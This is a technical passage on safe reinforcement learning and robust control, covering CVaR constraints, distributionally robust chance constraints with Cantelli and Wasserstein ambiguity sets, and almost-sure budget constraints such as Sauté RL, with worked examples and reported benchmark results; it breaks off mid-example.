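### Learning under a CVaR limit

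A reinforcement learning agent has to estimate the tail of the cost distribution from experience. An ordinary critic is a network that predicts the average future cost of an action, while a distributional critic predicts the whole distribution of that cost, usually as a list of quantiles. To learn the 90% quantile, the training loss weights underestimates nine times as heavily as overestimates, so the prediction converges to the value that one outcome in ten exceeds.

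Zhang and Weng (2021), in *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, used such critics in a general method that accepts limits on the average, the variance, CVaR or the probability of reaching bad states. For CVaR, they compute the value separately for each starting state and average the results, which can hide dangerous starting states. For example, if half of all starts always incur a cost of 100 and the rest incur none, the averaged CVaR is 50, but the worst tenth of episodes have a cost of 100.

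A recent method for robot navigation, by He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, keeps the allowance in the state:

1. Start each episode with an allowance u, the current estimate of the value at risk, and subtract costs from it as they occur, rescaling for the discount.
2. Train a critic to predict the quantiles of future cost, given the state, the allowance and the action.
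3. Average the predicted quantiles that exceed the remaining allowance, and update the policy to raise reward minus λ times this average.
4. After a batch of episodes, raise u if more than a fraction α of them cost at least u, and lower it if fewer did.
5. Adjust λ according to the measured costs and the budget.

The last step enforces a weaker constraint than the one stated. He and colleagues raise λ when u plus the average episode cost exceeds the budget, but the CVaR is u plus the average excess over u divided by α. Policy B has u = 0 and an average cost of 5, so under a budget of 10 λ would fall, although the CVaR is 50. If λ reaches 0, the tail estimate no longer affects the policy.

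In simulation, their robot reached its goal in 98.3% of runs and collided in 1.7%. A method that limits average cost had a lower average cost, 1.17 against 1.52, but collided in 4% of runs. Two earlier CVaR methods collided in 12% and 24% of runs, so the choice of constraint explains only part of the difference in collision rates.

Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, instead update the multiplier using the measured CVaR of recent episodes, which matches the constraint directly. Their critic predicts the tail of future cost from the present state, without accounting for the cost already incurred in the episode. The policy is therefore trained on risk measured from the present state, as in the example of the robot at the junction, while the multiplier depends on risk measured from the start of the episode. The method had the lowest average cost on seven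 of ten benchmark tasks, but the tables don't report the tail cost that it targets.

Training on CVaR does not guarantee a safe tail. Tetteh and Fleming trained policies that met a CVaR budget on most simulated running tasks but on none of their four navigation tasks.

### Ten episodes out of ten thousand

The smaller α is, the fewer episodes are used to estimate the CVaR. With α = 0.1%, a batch of 10,000 episodes has ten in its tail, so the estimate is the average of ten costs. Hou and colleagues tested each trained policy on 20 episodes, so their CVaR over the worst 5% was the largest cost they saw. Training has the same problem because each update depends only on the tail episodes, and older samples lose relevance as the policy changes.

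Suppose a policy hits a person once in 100,000 runs, at a cost of 5,000. Its true CVaR with α = 0.1% is 50, five times the budget of 10. A batch of 10,000 runs has about a 90% chance of containing no collision, and the estimate is then 0. With at least one collision, the estimate is 500 or more, so no batch of this size can give the correct value.

A distributional critic shares information between similar states, which helps with common costs, but its resolution is limited. The main method that Tetteh and Fleming tested predicts 16 quantiles, and its penalty averages the top four, or the worst 25%. Isolating the worst 0.1% would take at least a thousand evenly spaced quantiles. Keswani and colleagues use a network that can output any quantile on request, and they prove that the error in the CVaR is at most the typical error in the quantiles divided by √α. This bound is about 3 times the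 typical quantile error for α = 10% and 32 times for α = 0.1%.

Critics can also assume a shape for the cost distribution. WCSAC, a 2021 algorithm that He and colleagues used as a comparison, treats future cost as Gaussian and estimates CVaR from its mean and variance. For policy C, whose cost has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 158, this gives a CVaR of about 540 at α = 0.1%, while the true value is 5,000.

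Hou and colleagues train five cost critics on different random selections of the data and penalise actions on which the critics disagree, rather than estimating the tail. When they removed part of the training data, disagreement rose in the missing region, so it does detect gaps in experience. But five critics trained on data without collisions can all predict that a dangerous action is harmless, and Hou and colleagues state that their penalty is neither a tail probability nor a safety guarantee.

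## Chance constraints when the probability distribution is uncertain

A chance constraint can allow more risk than intended if the assumed probability distribution is wrong. If the error is Gaussian, a margin of 2.33 standard deviations limits the risk to 1%. If the error instead follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails, and has the same mean and standard deviation, the risk is 1.4%. An operator might never notice that difference. But at a margin of 3.72 standard deviations, the risk rises from 0.01% under the Gaussian to 0.38% under the t distribution, which is 38 times as much. The choice of distribution matters most for the rarest events, where there is the least data to check it.

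Using observed data instead of an assumed distribution doesn't remove the uncertainty. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) warns that the data may represent the true distribution poorly and may miss changes after deployment. Optimisation adds to the error because it favours decisions that happen to look good in the dataset. In *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) describe the resulting optimizer's curse, in which a decision tuned to one dataset often performs worse on another, even if both come from the same distribution.

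A distributionally robust chance constraint requires the limit to hold for a whole family of distributions:

P_Q(C > d) ≤ ε for every distribution Q in 𝒫.

The family 𝒫 is called the ambiguity set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much a newsvendor should stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand.

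### From one distribution to all of them

If the ambiguity set 𝒫 holds a single distribution, the constraint is the ordinary chance constraint. At the other extreme, if the designer knows only that the disturbance lies in a bounded set W, 𝒫 contains every distribution on W and the constraint is the robust one.

Suppose W contains all pedestrian speeds up to two metres per second, and the delivery robot would exceed its budget at one of those speeds. The family of all distributions on W includes the one in which every pedestrian walks at exactly that speed, so the worst-case probability of a violation is 1. If no speed in W breaks the budget, the worst-case probability is 0. Any ε below 100% therefore gives the same constraint. Kuhn and colleagues state the corresponding result for worst-case average losses. Useful ambiguity sets lie between a single known distribution and the family of all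 distributions on W.

### Knowing only the mean and variance

Let the episode cost have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let 𝒫 contain every distribution with those two values. Cantelli's inequality gives the largest probability that any of them can put on a high cost. It follows from Markov's inequality. For any u ≥ 0, an episode that costs at least μ + kσ has (C − μ + uσ)² ≥ (k + u)²σ². The average of the left-hand side is (1 + u²)σ², so

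P(C ≥ μ + kσ) ≤ (1 + u²) / (k + u)².

The right-hand side is smallest at u = 1/k, where it equals 1/(1 + k²). Setting that equal to ε and solving for k gives the margin

k = √((1 − ε)/ε),

and the constraint becomes μ + kσ ≤ d. The table compares this margin with the Gaussian one, in standard deviations.

| Allowed probability ε | Gaussian margin | Mean-and-variance margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.28 | 3 |
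| 1% | 2.33 | 9.95 |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 100 |
| 0.0001% | 4.75 | 1,000 |

The Gaussian margin grows slowly as ε shrinks, while the margin without the Gaussian assumption grows tenfold each time ε falls by a factor of a hundred. If a robot's position error has a standard deviation of 10 cm and the designer splits a 1% risk evenly over 100 steps, the robot must stay 37 cm from obstacles under the Gaussian assumption and 10 metres without it, which is more room than most pavements have.

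The margin can't be any smaller, because one distribution in the family reaches the bound. It puts probability ε on a cost k standard deviations above the mean and the rest on a cost slightly below the mean. Rare catastrophes have distributions like this. The delivery robot's policy C, which costs 5,000 in 0.1% of runs and nothing otherwise, is the worst case for ε = 0.1%, since 5,000 is √999 = 31.6 standard deviations above its mean. For position errors, though, the designer may have good reason to exclude such a distribution. If the errors are symmetric, the margin falls to 1/√(2ε), or 7.07 standard deviations at ε = 1%, still about three times the Gaussian margin.

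Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2018), in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, object that sets of distributions defined only by a mean and variance stay conservative however much data the designer collects. More data improves the estimates of the mean and variance, but very different distributions can share both.

### When the worst case is a CVaR constraint

A CVaR limit at level ε implies the chance constraint, so a worst-case CVaR limit over any ambiguity set is a safe substitute for the distributionally robust chance constraint. Zymler, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) proved in *Distributionally Robust Joint Chance Constraints with Second-Order Moment Information* that the two are equivalent when the designer knows the mean and variance and there is a single safety limit whose formula is concave or quadratic in the uncertain quantities.

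The two-point distribution makes this plausible. The fraction ε of its episodes with the highest cost all have cost μ + kσ, so their average, the CVaR, is also μ + kσ. No other distribution with the same mean and variance has a higher CVaR. Under a Gaussian, the value at risk and the CVaR differ. At ε = 1%, they are 2.33 and 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, respectively.

If the mean and variance are correct, a policy with μ + kσ ≤ d therefore limits both the probability of a violation and the average cost of its worst episodes. With several safety limits, the designer must first choose a weight for each. Chen and colleagues note that the equivalence still holds if the weights are optimal, but that finding optimal weights is a non-convex problem.

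### Learning with the Cantelli margin

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, which Rohan Tangri and Jan-Peter Calliess of Oxford posted in January 2026 and revised in September, brings the margin into reinforcement learning. Their method, Canary, extends CPO, the 2017 method that re-solves a small optimisation problem at each update. It replaces the limit on the average cost with

(1/ε − 1)σ² ≤ (d − μ)² and μ ≤ d,

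which is the condition μ + kσ ≤ d in squared form.

A learner needs a cost for each step, but the variance of the total cost can't be split directly into per-step amounts. However, σ² equals the average of C², minus μ², and C² can be split. If y is the cost so far and the next step costs c, the square of the total rises by c² + 2yc. For steps that cost 1, 2 and 3, the increments are 1, 8 and 27, which add up to 6² = 36. Canary therefore adds y to the state and learns to predict future increments as well as future costs.

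Each update maximises reward subject to the two conditions and the usual limit on how far the policy may move. If no permitted step meets the variance condition, the algorithm moves towards meeting it while keeping the average within budget. If no permitted step can keep the average within budget, it reduces the average first.

The margin also has a statistical advantage. Estimates of the mean and variance use every episode with a nonzero cost, whereas a CVaR estimate depends only on the tail episodes. Tangri and Calliess prove that, under several assumptions, the relative noise of their estimates stays bounded as ε shrinks, while that of the alternatives grows without limit.

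The experiments used a 2% limit on three simulated tasks, with 30 training runs per method. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs on a limited battery. In PointGoal, a robot heads for a target among hazards, and in IcyLake, an agent crosses a grid with icy tiles. CPO received a cost of 1 for each episode over budget, and the two CVaR methods limited the average cost of the worst 2%. The table gives averages over the second half of training.

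| Method | EcoAnt: over budget | EcoAnt: reward | PointGoal: over budget | PointGoal: reward | IcyLake: over budget | IcyLake: reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canary | 0.2% | 81 | 1.1% | 4.0 | 1.6% | 0.67 |
| CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 123 | 1.5% | 6.4 | 2.0% | 0.93 |
| CPPO (PPO with a CVaR limit) | 4.8% | 48 | 4.5% | 7.3 | 35.4% | 1.0 |
| CPO | 3.0% | 203 | 6.0% | 12.1 | 4.1% | 0.96 |
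| PPO, no limit | 69.4% | 1,321 | 51.2% | 69.0 | 30.8% | 1.0 |

Canary had the lowest violation rate on every task but usually gave up reward to achieve this. It kept violations within 2% in all 30 EcoAnt runs and in 87% of the runs on each of the other tasks. CVaR-CPO also did so in 87% of PointGoal runs, but in only 53% of IcyLake runs and no EcoAnt runs.

In EcoAnt and PointGoal, though, every training run ended with the variance condition still violated. At ε = 2% the margin should be 7 standard deviations, but the median policy had 6.1 in EcoAnt and 5.0 in PointGoal. At those margins, Cantelli's inequality guarantees only that the violation rate is at most 2.6% and 3.8%, respectively. The true rates were lower because the real cost distributions were milder than the worst case. They were still far from Gaussian, and a Gaussian with the same mean and variance would understate the violation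 rate by a factor of two million in EcoAnt and 30,000 in PointGoal.

Canary is robust to the shape of the distribution, but it assumes that its estimates of the mean and variance are right. Like the other estimates, these fail when catastrophes are rare. In a batch without a collision, the delivery robot's policy C has a measured mean and variance of zero, so it passes. Tangri and Calliess say that the method's stability requires a dense cost signal, meaning that far more than a fraction ε of episodes incur a cost. Battery use produces such a signal, but collisions are too rare to do so.

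### Wasserstein balls around the data

A designer can build the ambiguity set around the observed data instead of fixing the mean and variance. The set then includes every distribution close to the data. Closeness can be measured by the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. If the data are 1,000 recorded pedestrian speeds, each has a weight of 1/1,000, so raising one of them by 5 metres per second gives a distribution 0.005 metres per second away from the data. A Wasserstein ball of radius β contains every distribution within a distance β of the data.

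A relative-entropy set around a finite dataset contains only distributions that reweight the outcomes already in the data. As Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out, it therefore never contains the true distribution if that distribution is continuous. A Wasserstein ball also contains distributions that give probability to outcomes that are not in the data.

Chen and colleagues give an exact test for a chance constraint over the ball. An adversary who wants to break the constraint should move the observations nearest to the unsafe set, because those are the cheapest to move. The policy passes if pushing a fraction ε of the data into the unsafe set costs at least β. Dividing both sides by ε, the nearest fraction ε of the observations must lie on average at least

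β/ε

away from the unsafe set.

Suppose the robot can cope with pedestrians up to some speed v, with 1,000 recorded speeds, ε = 1% and β = 0.01 metres per second. Then v must exceed the average of the ten fastest recorded speeds by at least 1 metre per second. If ε is 0.01%, it covers only a tenth of one observation, and v must exceed the fastest recorded speed by at least 100 metres per second. This margin grows in proportion to 1/ε, faster than the Cantelli margin. A designer can cap it by assuming that no human runs faster than 13 metres per second. Once v reaches that speed, no distribution in the set gives any probability to a pedestrian faster than v, and the chance constraint becomes a robust one.

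The test is simple for a fixed policy but hard to optimise over, because observations that are already unsafe count as distance zero, which makes the problem non-convex. For linear limits, the exact version needs a yes-or-no variable for every observation. The worst-case CVaR substitute counts an unsafe observation as a negative distance. Suppose one pedestrian in the data is 5 metres per second too fast, nine others are 1 metre per second short of v, and ε = 1%. The average distance moved is 9/1,000 = 0.009 under the exact test and (9 − 5)/1,000 = 0.004 under the substitute. With β = 0.005, the exact test accepts the policy and the CVaR version rejects it. Chen and colleagues count this as a weakness of the substitute, which can produce much worse solutions. The stricter version may still be the better constraint for a designer who cares how far a violation goes.

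### Choosing the radius

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show how large the ball must be to contain the true distribution with confidence 1 − δ. For N independent observations of m uncertain quantities, with m ≠ 2 and N large enough, the radius is

β = ( log(c₁/δ) / (c₂N) )^(1/max(m, 2)),

where c₁ and c₂ are constants that depend on m and on the tails of the distribution. If the true distribution lies in the ball, any policy that meets the limit throughout the ball also meets it in reality, even if the designer chose the policy after looking at the data. The probability that this guarantee fails is at most δ.

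The data needed to shrink the radius grows quickly with m, the number of uncertain quantities. Halving the radius takes four times as much data when m = 1 and 1,024 times as much when m = 10. A controller that plans 20 steps ahead with two disturbances per step has m = 40.

The theorem also requires light tails, meaning that extreme values become rarer at least exponentially fast. Bounded disturbances satisfy this, but the Student's t distribution from the start of this section does not. The constants depend on how light the tails are, which the designer has to assume. The observations must also come from the conditions in which the system will operate. If those conditions change, the radius needs to be larger, and the formula doesn't give the size of the increase.

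Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn consider this radius too conservative in practice and recommend choosing it by cross-validation or bootstrapping, that is, by trying several radii on held-back or resampled data. That seems sensible for ordinary costs, but if a failure occurs once in 100,000 runs, the held-back data will usually contain none, so the smallest radius will look best.

### Wasserstein sets in control and reinforcement learning

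Cherenson, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties*, built a safety filter for vehicles around such a set. The filter lets a fast but unsafe controller drive for as long as possible and then hands over to a backup controller that can bring the vehicle to a safe region. At every time step it does the following:

1. For each candidate handover time, simulate N runs with disturbances from a nominal model.
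2. Count a run as a failure if it comes within Lβ of breaking a limit, where L is the most that a unit change in the disturbances can change the safety margin.
3. Convert the count into an upper bound on the failure probability that holds with confidence 1 − δ.
4. Pick the latest handover time whose bound is within the allowance, or keep the previous plan if there is none.

Cherenson and colleagues tested the method on models of a simple vehicle, a Formula 1 car and an F-16 fighter jet. It is fast enough because it searches over only one number, the handover time. They cite, for comparison, a distributionally robust nonlinear predictive controller that can take hundreds of seconds per step.

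The extra margin Lβ doesn't grow as ε shrinks, because the filter uses the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which measures the furthest that any part of the probability has to move instead of the average. Each disturbance may therefore be off by at most β. This avoids the conservatism of an ordinary Wasserstein ball by excluding rare, large disturbances. The set covers a sensor that is always slightly wrong, but not a 0.01% chance of something far outside the model, which an ordinary ball could include because moving so little probability adds little to the average distance.

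The guarantee also assumes that the designer knows β. When β is unknown, Cherenson and colleagues treat it as a tuning parameter that trades performance against robustness, which they describe as common practice. A radius tuned until the car drives fast enough is no longer evidence about the true distribution. The guarantee applies separately at each time step, so the risk over a whole mission can exceed ε, as it can for other controllers that replan.

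Other recent controllers simplify the constraint. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic MPC under Disturbance-Affine Feedback Policies* (2026) uses the worst-case CVaR substitute, which reduces to linear inequalities. *Distributionally Robust Data-Driven Predictive Control for Stochastic LTI Systems* (2026) derives a radius for which a CVaR limit holds with a stated confidence, given a bound on the learned predictor's error. *Sampled-Data Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control of Multiplicative Systems* (2026) enforces a robust constraint instead, on the grounds that the distributionally robust chance constraint would make the problem intractable.

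The usual approach in reinforcement learning puts a Wasserstein ball around the next-state probabilities for each state and action. According to the survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent maximises its return against the worst-case probabilities in each ball. *A Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning Framework for Constrained Urban EV Dispatch* (2026) trains an electric vehicle dispatcher on a similar worst-case value. This approach protects the average return against model errors but does not limit the probability of a violation.

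### Hazards outside the set

A distributionally robust chance constraint, like an ordinary one, does not account for the size of a violation. Power grid operators also care how far a line exceeds its limit, so *Distributionally Robust Optimal Power Flow with Contextual Information* (2021) replaces the joint chance constraint with a CVaR version.

The ambiguity set also covers only the quantities that the designer chose to model. A ball around the distribution of recorded pedestrian speeds includes distributions with faster pedestrians than any recorded, but however large its radius, it does not account for a cyclist, a failed brake or a pedestrian who changes course because of the robot. If the robot's policy changes how people behave, a ball centred on data collected under the old policy is centred on the wrong distribution.

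## Almost-sure constraints and how policies are made to meet them

Errors in estimated probabilities matter less for the almost-sure constraint, P(C ≤ d) = 1, because it depends only on which outcomes are possible. A pedestrian who steps out in 0.1% of runs rules out the same actions as one who steps out in half of them. If random disturbances can be arbitrarily large, there may be no policy that satisfies the constraint. When there is one, the best policy usually depends on the history as well as the current state.

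### Why the agent must track its spending

Suppose an episode has two steps and a budget of 10 that the total cost must never exceed. At each step the agent can play safe, which earns and costs nothing, or take a risk, which earns 1 and costs either 0 or 10 with equal probability. An agent with no record of past costs can take only one risk, for a reward of 1, because two risks cost 20 in a quarter of episodes. An agent that tracks its costs can take the first risk and repeat it only if the first one cost nothing. Its average reward is 1 + 0.5 · 1 = 1.5, and its total cost never exceeds 10. An expected-cost limit of 10 would let the agent take both risks every time, for a reward of 2, but a quarter of the episodes would cost twice the budget.

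An agent that doesn't remember how much of its budget it has spent can lose an arbitrarily large amount of reward. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which the first step uses either the whole budget or none of it, with equal probability, and the second step offers a reward x for an action that uses the whole budget. An agent without memory must always decline and earns nothing, while one with memory can accept whenever the budget is unspent and earns x/2 on average.

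Besides the current state, the agent only needs to know its remaining budget, which starts at d and falls by the cost of each step. In *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) proved that when each step's cost is 0 or 1, a policy that sees only these two things can earn as much reward as any policy that sees the full history. Lu and Yi later used the remaining budget as an extra variable for chance constraints.

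### Planning over pairs of state and accumulated cost

McMahan and Zhu study the anytime constraint, which requires the accumulated cost to stay within the budget at every moment, with probability one. If costs are never negative, this is the same as limiting the episode cost, because the accumulated cost can't fall. The two differ when some costs are negative. For example, a car that starts with a full 50-litre tank, needs 60 litres for a trip and takes on 40 along the way has a net use of 20 litres, but it runs out of fuel if the filling station is more than 50 litres into the trip.

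Their method turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one:

1. Start with the pair of the starting state and an accumulated cost of 0.
2. From each pair, allow only the actions for which every possible cost keeps the total within the budget, and list the pairs that can follow.
3. Work backwards from the last step to find the best allowed action for each pair. A pair with no allowed action gets a value of −∞, which steers the agent away from dead ends.

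In the two-step example, the second step has two pairs, one with a total of 0 and one with a total of 10. The risk is allowed only in the pair with a total of 0, and the best reward is 1.5.

The method is exact, but the number of possible totals can double at every step. With costs of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, every combination of choices gives a different total. On problems with randomly drawn costs, the method already took about a minute for 15 steps. It is much faster when costs are round numbers, because many combinations then share a total.

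McMahan and Zhu also proved that deterministic policies are enough. Any randomised policy that satisfies the constraint can be made deterministic by replacing each random choice with whichever of its possible actions leads to the highest expected reward. All of those actions already had to keep within the budget, so the new policy does too, and its expected reward is at least as high. Under an expected-cost limit, by contrast, the best policy may have to randomise.

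#### Jumps in the best reward

Under an almost-sure constraint, a slight change in the budget can make the best achievable reward jump. If the only useful action earns 1 and costs exactly 10, the best reward is 1 with a budget of 10 and 0 with a budget of 9.99. Under an expected-cost limit of 9.99, the agent could still take the action with probability 0.999 and earn 0.999 on average. A tiny error in a measured cost can therefore make a large difference under an almost-sure constraint, and linear programming, the standard tool for expected-cost limits, doesn't work.

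#### Why exact solutions are hard

Finding the best policy is NP-hard even with one state, two actions and no randomness, because the knapsack problem is a special case.

With two budgets, finding any policy that meets both is NP-hard. The NP-hard problem of splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums can be turned into a problem of this kind. At each step the agent adds the next number to the first cost or the second, and each budget is half the sum of the list. A policy can meet both budgets only if an equal split exists. So no efficient method can guarantee even a roughly good policy unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

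For problems with one budget, McMahan and Zhu simplify the computation by rounding accumulated costs down to a coarse grid. The resulting policy earns at least as much reward as the best policy that stays within the budget, but it may exceed the budget by a margin that the designer chooses, such as 10%. Shrinking the budget beforehand prevents the overspending, but even a small cut can sharply reduce the reward. In tests on random problems of up to 50 steps, the policies computed with the original and reduced budgets earned similar rewards even in the worst of ten trials. With a 10% margin, problems of 100 steps took about two seconds to solve.

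McMahan's approximation scheme, which rounds rewards instead of costs, avoids the overshoot. It applies to almost-sure and anytime constraints if the planner uses the largest cost over the possible next states instead of the average. Both kinds of rounding need a model or a table of states, and neither is available for a walking robot with dozens of continuous measurements.

### Learning which actions are unsafe

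A learner without a model has to discover which actions can lead to harm. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, keep this question separate from reward. Their agent receives a damage signal D, which is 1 after an unsafe event and 0 otherwise, and first has to avoid all damage. It learns a barrier function B(s, a), which is 0 if some way of continuing from state s and action a avoids damage with certainty, and −∞ if none does. All entries start at 0. After each step the agent updates

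B(s, a) ← B(s, a) + log(1 − D) + max over a′ of B(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state. Since log 1 = 0 and log 0 = −∞, an entry changes only if damage occurred or if every action in the next state already has a value of −∞. A robot that hits a wall first rules out the last action before the impact. Later it rules out the earlier actions that left it moving too fast to stop.

A single failure rules out an action, because it proves that the probability of failure isn't zero. The algorithm never rules out a safe action, so once the barrier is complete, the safe policies are exactly those that choose only permitted actions. A designer can then change the reward without relearning the barrier.

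The drawback is that the learner treats an action as safe until it sees the damage. Castellano and colleagues bound the expected number of samples needed to complete the barrier by

(L + 1) · (K/ρ) · log(K + 1),

where K is the number of state-action pairs, L is the longest delay between an unsafe action and its damage, and ρ is the smallest non-zero transition probability. If ρ is one in a million, the bound is a million times larger than for a system without randomness. The learner also has to survive each failure and try again. Castellano and colleagues accept that damage during training is unavoidable without a model.

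In a test of the method, a simulated robot in a five-metre square with an obstacle in the middle first learned the barrier, then learned to drive to a goal using only permitted actions. It reached the goal in all 100 test runs. An agent trained by ordinary Q-learning, which learns the value of each action from experience, reached it in 49 of 100 after 50,000 episodes. The comparison leaves out the two million episodes the robot spent learning the barrier, each of which ended in a crash or after 100 steps. The barrier is still useful if the robot will have many goals in the same place.

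#### The smallest budget that suffices

If the budget allows some damage, the agent needs to know how much it can still afford. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* defines k(s, a) as the smallest remaining budget with which the agent can take action a in state s and be certain of staying within the limit. It satisfies

k(s, a) = max over possible s′ of [ u + min over a′ of k(s′, a′) ],

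where u is 1 if damage is possible on the way to s′ and 0 otherwise. The agent may take an action only if its remaining budget is at least k(s, a).

In the two-step example, with 10 points of cost as one unit of damage, the rule gives k = 1 for the risk at either step and k = 0 for playing safe. With a budget of one unit, the agent may take the first risk. After a cost of 10 it has no budget left and must play safe, so the rule reproduces the best policy. The table needs no separate entry for each budget, and its only information about probabilities is which transitions are possible. Yu and colleagues point out that the guarantee for learning k from samples assumes a known positive lower bound on the non-zero probabilities, so rare hazards are a problem here too.

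### Sauté RL

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, made the remaining budget usable with neural networks. Their method changes the environment and leaves the learning algorithm as it is. At each step it adds the remaining budget b to the state and gives the agent the reward

r if b ≥ 0, and −n if b < 0,

where n is a large number. Any algorithm that maximises reward can then train the policy. With an infinite n, a policy that achieves the best value, if that value is finite, also solves the almost-sure problem.

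Training needs a finite penalty n, which weakens the safety guarantee. In the two-step example, an agent with no budget left earns 1 or −n with equal probability if it takes the second risk, so any n above 1 deters it. If the bad outcome has a probability of 0.1%, the average is 0.999 − 0.001n, and n must exceed 999 to deter it. With n = 200, the value in the double-pendulum experiments, the agent would take the risk. Sootla and colleagues proved that the optimal values under a finite penalty approach those under an infinite one as n grows, but they acknowledge that in some settings a large n may still give a poor approximation of the safe policy.

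Very large penalties also make training harder. In the double-pendulum task, raising the penalty n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of unusually costly runs, but some returned at 10,000 and 100,000. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems, because ordinary rewards lay between 0 and 1. The neural network also introduces errors near the edge of the budget. In addition, algorithms such as PPO commonly sample actions from a normal distribution, which gives unsafe actions some probability.

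The table below compares the methods on a simulated task in which a robot drives around a hazard to a goal, with a cost budget of 20. All of them build on trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO. The last two columns give the cost that 90% and 99% of runs stayed within.

| Method | Average reward | Average cost | 90% of runs | 99% of runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRPO, no limit | 2.89 | 16.2 | 52 | 55 |
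| CPO | 2.93 | 17.9 | 52 | 58 |
| TRPO with a learned multiplier | 2.96 | 19.2 | 52 | 55 |
| TRPO with a CVaR limit, worst 1% | 2.90 | 0.9 | 0 | 33 |
| Sauté TRPO | 2.77 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Sauté earned about 6% less reward than the best method and removed nearly all the high-cost runs. The table is unfair to the expected-cost methods in one respect, because Sootla and colleagues set the budget to roughly the average cost of the policy with no limit, so a limit on average cost had almost nothing to correct. A few Sauté runs still exceeded the budget. If 99% of its runs had zero cost, its average cost of 0.19 means that the other 1% averaged about 19.

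On simpler pendulum tasks, Sootla and colleagues saw no violations in 100 test episodes for each trained policy and called the policies safe with probability one. A policy that fails in 3% of episodes would pass that test about once in twenty tries.

Without the remaining budget in its state, the policy in the double-pendulum task stayed well below the budget and performed much worse. Including the remaining budget also lets the designer change the budget after training. A policy trained on budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100 kept to budgets of 40 and 80 better than one trained only on a budget of 60.

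Sauté does nothing to prevent violations during training. A follow-up paper, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022), starts training with a small budget and gradually raises it towards the real one, lowering it if costs run too high. This reduced violations, but the paper describes avoiding them completely as next to impossible without a model.

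### Penalising the size of the overshoot

Because Sauté's penalty is flat, the learner gets little guidance on how to make a bad violation smaller. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, make this criticism and instead require

E[max(C − d, 0)] ≤ 0.

The quantity inside the average is never negative, so its average can be zero only if C ≤ d with probability one. The formula is therefore the almost-sure constraint, written as an average that a Lagrangian method can handle. Implementations allow a small positive tolerance, partly because the multiplier could never fall without one.

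They compared several versions on a navigation task with a budget of 25, using 1,000 test episodes for each of five trained policies:

| Budget in the state? | What the constraint limits | Reward | Average cost | Runs over budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | Average cost | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% |
| Yes | Average cost | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% |
| Yes | Average overshoot | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% |
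| Yes, trained on many budgets | Average overshoot | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% |

Adding the budget to the state did not by itself reduce violations, because a limit on the average cost gives the agent no reason to use that information. The version trained for a single budget came closest to meeting the almost-sure constraint, but it exceeded its budget in about one run in 140. Training on many budgets produced a more flexible policy that earned more reward but exceeded its budget 13 times as often.

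Tracking undiscounted cost also worked better in the experiments. The discounted version, which performed much worse than the others, divides the remaining budget by γ at every step, so with γ = 0.99 a cost of 1 at the start counts as about 152 after 500 steps.

### Filtering actions by the remaining budget

Other recent methods use the remaining budget to block actions. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) learns only from recorded data and removes actions that would lead to a state the agent can't handle safely with the budget it has left. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) converts the remaining budget and time into a cost threshold for the next action and replaces actions that exceed it. If the threshold never exceeds the remaining budget, the total cost stays within the full budget, provided that the system predicts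 each action's cost correctly and always has an action available that meets the threshold.

*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) applies the idea to language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A cost function scores the tokens for safety, and the method tracks the remaining budget as the answer grows, changing the objective to keep the budget from falling below zero. The almost-sure guarantee applies to these scores, so it does not rule out a harmful answer that the cost function rates as harmless.

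## Whether almost-sure safety is achievable under random disturbances

Every method for meeting an almost-sure constraint needs at least one policy that can satisfy it, and whether such a policy exists depends mainly on the disturbances. For simplicity, suppose the designer chooses a safe set of states, assigns a cost of 1 to every step outside it and sets the budget to 0. The system must then stay in the safe set with probability one.

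### The survival bound

The obstacle is the one that rules out joint limits over an unlimited episode. If every step carries a chance of at least p of leaving the safe set, whatever the controller does, then

P(safe for n steps) ≤ (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is one in a million, the bound falls to 37% after a million steps, or under three hours for a robot that makes 100 decisions per second.

To see how Gaussian noise produces such a p, take a system with a single number x as its state, which moves to

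x′ = 1.2x + u + w.

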